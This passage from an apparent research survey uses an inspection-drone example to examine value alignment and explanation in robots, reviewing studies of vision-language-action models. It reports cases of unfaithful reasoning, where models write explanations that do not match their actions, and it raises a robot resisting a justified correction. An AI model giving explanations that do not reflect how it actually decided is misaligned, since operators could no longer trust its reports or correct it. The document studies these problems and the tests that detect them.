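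Operators can also be wrong about the danger. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* points out that current learning methods assume the people giving the training signals understand the dangers. An operator who hasn't noticed the worker might order the drone back to the direct route. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes simulations that compared a robot that follows literal orders with one that acts on its estimate of what the person wants. The second kind could save the worker here, but if its estimate were wrong, it could also resist a justified correction when one is most needed. It seems safer for the drone to tell the operator about the worker and wait for confirmation, if it has enough charge.

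Some deliberate corrections still harm somebody, because the correction loop favours whoever controls the robot. If the owner lowers the weight on safety to get more photographs, the drone becomes better aligned with the owner but less aligned with the worker. Experiments avoid this problem by letting one person decide what counts as right. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) gives the person and the robot separate reward functions instead of assuming a single true one, but it leaves out bystanders.

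Besides relying on the regulator's hard limits, designers can lock some weights so that the operator can't change them. They can also record who made each change and why. Harvard SEAS's *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden "Alignment Discretion" Shaping AI Behavior* reports a similar gap in language model training, where people mark the better of two answers but the data omits their reasons. A log entry such as "less weight on safety, to finish by Friday" won't protect the worker during the flight, but it may discourage the owner from making the change and would help an inspector afterwards.

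### Values on the next flight

The drone may report its new weights correctly but not act on them, for example if its route planner uses an older copy or applies the weights only before take-off. A correction could then change the drone's explanations without changing how it flies, and the operator would have more reason to believe that the drone had improved.

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) compares several ways of testing whether a robot's goals match a person's. A tester can ask for the robot's reward weights, which of two trajectories it prefers, or what it would do in particular situations. In one of the test worlds, a robot passes only if it chooses an action the person would consider best in every situation on the test. A drone with the right reward weights but an outdated planner could pass a test of its weights and still fail this one by choosing the wrong actions.

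The most useful test cases are close to the point where the choice should change. With the original weights and a 4% chance of a person below, the direct route scores 0.884 and the detour 0.88, so the drone should fly direct. At 6%, the direct route scores 0.876, so the drone should take the detour. If it chooses correctly in both cases, its weight on safety probably influences the route. With the smaller of the two corrections, the drone should fly home when the detour offers eight photographs and continue when it offers nine.

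*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* reports that Sanneman and Shah statistically analysed alignment between people's goals and an agent's reward function and found two underlying factors, which they called "feature alignment" and "policy alignment". If the names are a fair guide, a robot can take the right things into account and still behave wrongly, so testers need to check both. Even a good set of test cases covers only situations that somebody imagined. If the drone measures risk by looking for people on the ground, tests on open ground will not show how it treats a person on a roof.

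### Changing the operator instead

Explanations can also bring a robot and its operator into agreement by changing the operator's mind. An operator who was about to call the drone home might agree to let it continue after hearing that four more photographs outweigh the risk to it. Players in the treasure hunt followed the drones more often after seeing only the predicted results. Some systems aim for this kind of change. Sanneman and Shah describe a technique by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes that infers a person's reward function from their actions and explains what the person seems to be missing.

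Explanations can change an operator's mind, which is often desirable. An operator who wants the drone to take the direct route because they haven't seen the worker should change their mind. It is a problem, however, if the operator already knows the facts and an explanation shifts their priorities towards the drone's, because agreement would then rise without any change in the drone's values.

The experiments by Sukkerd and Yuan can't show how often this happens. Both gave participants written priorities and measured success against them, so nobody had reason to abandon those priorities. Real operators may be unsure how much a photograph is worth, and they have no price list on the screen to remind them.

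Researchers could test for persuasion by asking operators to choose between sample missions before they hear any explanations and again several weeks later. If the drone's weights have moved towards the operators' first answers, the corrections have worked. If only the operators' answers have changed, the explanations have persuaded the operators. Presenting the losses along with the gains, as Sukkerd's template does, may make this less likely by also giving operators a reason to disagree.

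## Robots controlled by learned models

An operator can lower the weight on coverage only if the drone has such a weight. Some of the newest robots run on neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a separate list of goals and values. Whatever makes such a robot prefer a detour may be spread across billions of learned numbers, where neither the operator nor a second program can look it up. Developers can have the model write out its reasoning, give it rules in plain language, compute an explanation from what it has learned, or try to read its internal states.

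### Images and instructions in, movements out

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start with a model trained on internet text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with 2.9 billion parameters. One part converts the camera image into a form that a language model can process. The language model takes this and the instruction as input, generates a short text about the scene and the next step, and then outputs ten movements at once, each represented by seven numbers. After ten simulation steps, the process repeats with a new image. Many VLAs output movements without generating such a text first.

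An inspection drone controlled by a VLA might learn from recordings of human pilots. If the pilots flew around people, the drone probably would too. But engineers could not tell from the model's parameters how many photographs the pilots would have given up to avoid a person. And if no pilot ever encountered a worker half hidden by a tank, the recordings would not determine what the drone does in that situation.

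Some developers put a second learned model above the VLA to make plans. Google DeepMind released such a pair in July 2026. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the VLA can control a whole humanoid robot. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, monitors the room, works out the steps of a task, has the VLA carry them out and tracks progress. Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers can give the planner a VLA or a navigation program as a tool to call when needed.

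A plan in words is easier to inspect than a stream of motor commands, and it resembles the intention a BDI agent stores. But the planner's preference for one plan over another is as hard to look up as the VLA's preference for one movement over another. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, says that the robot "can explain its approach while performing an action", but it gives no evidence that these explanations are faithful.

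### Reasoning written before acting

A vision-language-action (VLA) model that reasons in text uses what it writes to help determine the robot's movements, so an operator could read the text and rewrite it to change them. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment by Zawalski and others in which rewriting the text based on human feedback raised a robot's success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

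Text that helps a robot succeed is not necessarily a faithful explanation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which only has to improve performance. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the result of its movements an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

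Trinh and colleagues tested whether the reasoning text influences the robot's movements. They used ten simulated tabletop tasks that share one scene, so only words can indicate which task the robot should do. They changed the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning text or both, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". In every case, the robot succeeded only if it completed the original task.

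| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Text based on the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows differ only in the reasoning text, so the text influenced what the robot did. Performance improved on all ten tasks when the text was correct. But Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of the normal rate, and it fell 38 points short. Part of the shortfall may come from the wrong instruction influencing the robot's movements directly. The conflict between the two texts, or the method of inserting the reasoning, may also have contributed.

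This was one model in simulation, and others behave differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another VLA, GraspVLA. In runs where the instruction and the model's reasoning named different tasks, it completed the task named in its reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the instructed one. Both tests concern the object or task named in the text, so they don't show whether a sentence such as "the worker matters more than the photographs" would change a drone's route.

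The way a model is trained affects how useful its reasoning is. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which introduced the model that Trinh and colleagues studied, reports that reasoning learned only by imitation did not protect performance when the effects of the robot's actions changed. Success fell by 32.0 points with the reasoning and 31.6 without it. The remedy was to reward the model for completing tasks, so that training favours reasoning that leads to success.

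That remedy doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving VLA, on 200 scenes. One version had an extra round of training by reward, and its planned path was often closer to a human driver's even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

### Consistency and its limits

Foutter and colleagues set a demanding standard for faithfulness. If someone overwrites a step in the reasoning, the later steps and the action must change to match, and no information may reach the action except through the reasoning. For example, if an engineer replaces "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in a car's reasoning, the car must turn right.

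Because this is generally impractical to build into training, they check something easier. They split the reasoning into a description of the scene, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, and ask whether

1. the description fits the image,
2. the justification fits the description,
3. the manoeuvre fits the justification,
4. the path fits the manoeuvre,
5. the path fits the justification.

The reasoning passes only if all five answers are yes. A faithful model would always pass, but an unfaithful one can also pass if it chooses the path through some other computation and produces a coherent explanation alongside it.

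On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a model with only basic training passed 27.7% of the time. Rewarding it for accurate paths raised this to 43.4%. Adding a consistency reward from a second model, trained to spot contradictions, raised it to 61.4% but made the paths slightly less accurate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the second model's training data and also judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect what Gemini tends to accept. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on 87% to 95% of the decisions.

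The results were much worse for rare dangers. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency responded properly in its reasoning 18.2% of the time and in its path 31.8% of the time. Both were proper, and the reasoning accounted for the path, 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. If each model answered once per scene, that is five scenes versus three, too few to show that either model is better. In one scene, Alpamayo generated text stating that the car would yield to a cyclist, but its path had the car steer without slowing down.

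The models had never trained on AI-generated images, so Foutter and colleagues treat these scores as an indication of the trend, not a measure of driving ability. Still, an operator would rely on the models' reasoning most in unusual situations.

There is more evidence on models that produce only text. According to Foutter and colleagues, researchers who altered or cut short these models' reasoning found that a plausible rationale need not reflect the computation behind the answer. Later work also found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions, and showed that many faithfulness tests are poor at identifying causes. More hopefully, Emmons and others, cited by Trinh and colleagues, found that when a text model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the computation has to appear in what it writes. This may not help much with a drone, since a network can probably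 learn to swerve around a worker without writing anything.

*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) describes another text-only test, in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged whether a person would find a robot's behaviour understandable. The models did very well on plain descriptions but failed when the descriptions included irrelevant or inconsistent details. Newer models may do better, but developers who want a language model to decide when an operator needs an explanation should repeat the test first.

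### Written rules and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Developers can also give a learned model its values through a *robot constitution*, a list of plain-language rules that the model receives along with its task. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents the approach as a way to cover common-sense dangers that nobody could list completely. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person.

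The same work introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether models recognise such dangers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced its successor, ASIMOV-2.0. One part tests whether a model can judge the risk and severity of injuries. In another, the model receives the limits of a particular robot body and must point to the objects that meet them. In a third, it must identify the last moment in a video when someone could have prevented the injury. Models trained on worked examples of reasoning about physical limits did better than all the leading general models of September 2025.

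A third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, was released with Gemini Robotics 2. Parada says it tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. These decisions are closer to the ones the drone must make when its battery is low.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. They give the scores only in a chart, and Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), mentions only "significant gains". Google DeepMind also tells users in the card not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. In a demonstration, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and had it resume work once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns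 that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

A constitution would let the drone answer "why did you leave the route?" by citing a rule, which the operator could read and change. But that rule may not have caused the detour. A model trained on millions of sensible texts might avoid people without any rule, and a high ASIMOV score wouldn't distinguish between the two cases. Engineers could check by deleting the rule and running the decision again. The limits for particular robot bodies in ASIMOV-2.0 partly test whether stated rules affect a model's decisions, because common sense isn't enough to determine how much a certain gripper may lift.

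Rules written in words also don't specify how much one consideration counts against another. A rule such as "avoid flying over people where possible" sets no threshold like the 5% implied by the inspection drone's original weights. The model has to supply one, which the operator could discover only by testing many cases.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) turns rules into exact formulas that a program can check against a robot's recorded movements. Each formula takes its threshold from a source such as a safety standard or a hardware limit, and gives a margin as well as a pass or fail. If the drone has to stay five metres from people and its closest approach is 6.2 metres, the margin is 1.2 metres. The results are good evidence of whether a robot kept to a limit, but they don't explain why. So far the benchmark covers only simulated scenes without people. Rules about how close a robot may come to someone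 would need extra signals and validation.

Such checks are necessary because a robot that performs its task well can still act unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a drone benchmark on which models that write excellent code often perform poorly on physical safety. It also reports that testers stopped trials of a leading model on a real robot after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

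### The probability of reaching the goal

Before VLAs, researchers looked for ways to explain the actions of robots that learn by trial and error. Such a robot typically chooses the action with the highest *Q-value*, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. Telling an operator that a detour has a Q-value of −0.181 would be accurate but wouldn't help them understand the choice. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, proposed giving the probability of success instead. For example, the robot could report that turning left gave it a 73.6% chance of reaching its destination.

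Their simplest method counts. If Tₜ is the number of times the robot took an action in a given situation during training, and Tₛ is the number of those that belonged to a successful run, then

P = Tₛ / Tₜ

One method estimates an action's probability of success by counting outcomes during training. A drone that took a detour 200 times and finished the mission 170 times would report 85%. The count includes poor attempts from early in training, and storing every step takes a lot of memory. A second method learns the probability alongside the Q-values, and a third calculates it from the Q-values with a logarithmic formula. In simulated navigation and object-sorting tasks, both of these methods gave results close to those from counting. Cruz and colleagues had not yet built a program to generate the explanations.

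The comparison shows that the methods using fewer resources estimate the probability of success well. It doesn't show that this probability is the robot's reason for acting, because the robot chooses by expected reward. If a drone earns one point per photograph and loses five for flying over a person, its expected reward is 10 − 5 = 5 points on the direct route and 8 on the detour, so it takes the detour. If "success" means photographing all ten joints, the detour has no chance of success, and an explanation based on that probability would contradict the drone's choice.

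Splitting the forecast works better. Cruz and colleagues mention a method that divides Q-values into parts, much like the reward bars in the strategy-game study. The drone would then report 10 for photographs and −5 for people on the direct route, and 8 and 0 on the detour. These figures faithfully explain its choice if it picks the route with the higher sum. But the designers have to reward photographs and safety separately during training, so they still have to write the values down.

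A VLA trained only on demonstrations does not forecast reward, so there is no forecast to split into parts. The nearest equivalent in current systems is a planner's estimate of progress. Hansen and Xu had ER 2 estimate from video which fifth of a task a robot had reached, and it was right 57.4% of the time. It was much more accurate, at 91.3%, in finding the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. An operator should therefore be careful with a statement such as "the survey is 60% complete" from a model like this.

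### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also examine the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. For example, they can train a small program, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether the image shows a person. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, engineers have to *steer* the network by changing the numbers and watch whether the robot behaves differently. If erasing the signal for "person below" makes the drone return to the direct route, that signal helped to cause the detour.

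Most research of this kind on robots has the more modest aim of diagnosing failures. *OGAM* (2026) combines tests of VLAs with a monitor of their *attention*, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. In the tests, OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, completed none of 24 new instructions that a robot could have carried out. In 43 of 87 attempts, including ones with impossible instructions, it performed or visibly began a task from its training instead. For instance, an instruction that mentioned the plate could make it handle the bowl, because it had learned to put the bowl on the plate. Three other VLAs didn't follow any of the instructions either.

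If an operator asked such a robot for its reasons, it might repeat the instruction even though the instruction had not determined its action. A monitor that showed the robot attending to the bowl would at least reveal the mismatch. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) cites another diagnostic method, VLA-Trace, which tracks a model's internal representations together with its behaviour.

Values are much harder to find in a network than objects. When engineers train a probe to detect people, they know what to look for. To find how a network weighs photographs against safety, they would need many pairs of situations in which that trade-off alone decides the action, and the network may not store it in any single place. Attention weights would show that the drone had attended to the worker, but not how much the worker's safety counted in its decision.

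### CoreSense's complaint about machine learning

CoreSense's partners say robots don't understand themselves, what they see, or what people say, and that machine learning isn't addressing the problem well. Their second periodic report, covering the period to March 2025, cites as evidence the "many childish errors, hallucinations and fake arguments" that learned systems produce.

Developers have made a lot of progress since then. Parada describes a humanoid that, when asked to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it to the shelves. The planner can run tasks that last several minutes, detect a failed step and retry it. The on-device VLA adapts to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. These are the developer's own reports, but they describe robots that respond to speech, sight and their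 own mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that robots understand none of these well.

Under the Madrid group's definition, a system understands a thing to the extent that its inferences about that thing are correct, whether a programmer wrote the model or a network learned it. ER 2 therefore understands coffee pouring fairly well and task progress less well.

The complaint is more convincing about unfamiliar situations. OpenVLA fell back on old tasks when it received new instructions, and the driving models rarely both responded properly to a painted hazard and gave a reason that matched the response. Reasoning that doesn't match the path is a fair example of what the partners call a fake argument. Learned systems also have no obvious way to report what matters to them, which value-oriented situation understanding would require. These weaknesses are real, but CoreSense has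 yet to show that its alternative, formal models of understanding, does better on any of them.

### Learned controllers under an explicit layer

A robot can have a *hybrid* design, in which an explicit layer holds the mission and values and chooses what to do, and a learned controller carries out the movements. The inspection drone, for example, could score its three options as before, record the scores, and pass the instruction "fly the detour" to a VLA.

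Parts of this design already exist. In *VoLo* (2026), a single vision-language model plans a task, calls a VLA as one of several tools, monitors it and stops it if something goes wrong. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists systems that check commands before a robot carries them out. One checks every command and returns a record of what the robot did. Another, for pouring, checks that a command makes sense and then that the movement is physically possible. These checks enforce limits, but they don't rank one value above another.

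Chen and Zhou (2026), in *WCM*, describe a more complete example, a robot with separate layers for sensing, reasoning, action and memory. Before each step, the reasoning layer produces a written reason, an action and the outcome it expects, ô. Afterwards the robot compares this with the actual outcome, o, and continues only if

Δ(o, ô) ≤ ε

where Δ measures the difference and ε is the largest difference the designers allow. Otherwise the robot reasons again or asks the user. It stores the scene, instruction, memory, reason, action and both outcomes, which is most of what a decision record needs. It doesn't store the alternatives or any ranking of values.

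The robot succeeded in an average of 73.8% of trials across nine real tasks, such as fetching objects and handing them over. Replacing its sensing layer with an ordinary vision-language model reduced success on one task, carrying a screwdriver to a drawer, from 69% to zero. Chen and Zhou, whose work the company Cyberbrain funded, report no test of whether the robot's written reasons were the ones it acted on. Their training method gives some reason to doubt that they were. Stronger models remove detours from the robot's recorded reasoning and correct inconsistent steps, and the robot then learns from the edited version. That probably improves its decisions, but it could also teach the robot to give cleaner reasons than the ones it acted on.

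A hybrid's explanation covers only the layer that kept the record. Suppose the explicit layer chooses the detour, but the VLA was trained mostly on straight flights along pipes and keeps following the pipe, much as OpenVLA returned to its trained tasks. The record then faithfully explains why the explicit layer chose the detour, but not why the drone stayed with the pipe.

The layers can also disagree when the controller has information that the planner lacks. If the worker is missing from its map, the explicit layer chooses the direct route with a score of 0.90. The VLA, which receives the camera image, may steer the drone around the worker anyway. This is the better action, but the record doesn't explain it. A truthful program would report that the drone departed from its plan for an unknown reason, whereas a language model asked to write an explanation might invent a reason.

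A language model planner between the two layers can change the values as it passes them on. For example, the explicit layer may accept a 4% chance that a person is below, but not a 6% chance. If the planner turns this into "take care around people", the VLA cannot recover the threshold.

Designers have to decide which layer takes priority when the explicit and learned layers conflict. Giving the explicit layer a veto works for a robot arm, which can usually stop safely. A drone with a low battery can't hover until the conflict is resolved, so the veto needs a fallback, such as landing at the nearest clear place, and the choice of fallback also depends on values.

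Comparing expected and actual outcomes could catch many of these conflicts, provided that the expected outcome includes what matters. If it includes only "eight photographs and a safe return", the drone can fly over the worker on the way home and still pass the check. Suppose it also includes staying five metres from people. Then, as long as a sensor detects the worker, the check will fail and the operator will learn that the controller didn't do what the explanation claimed.
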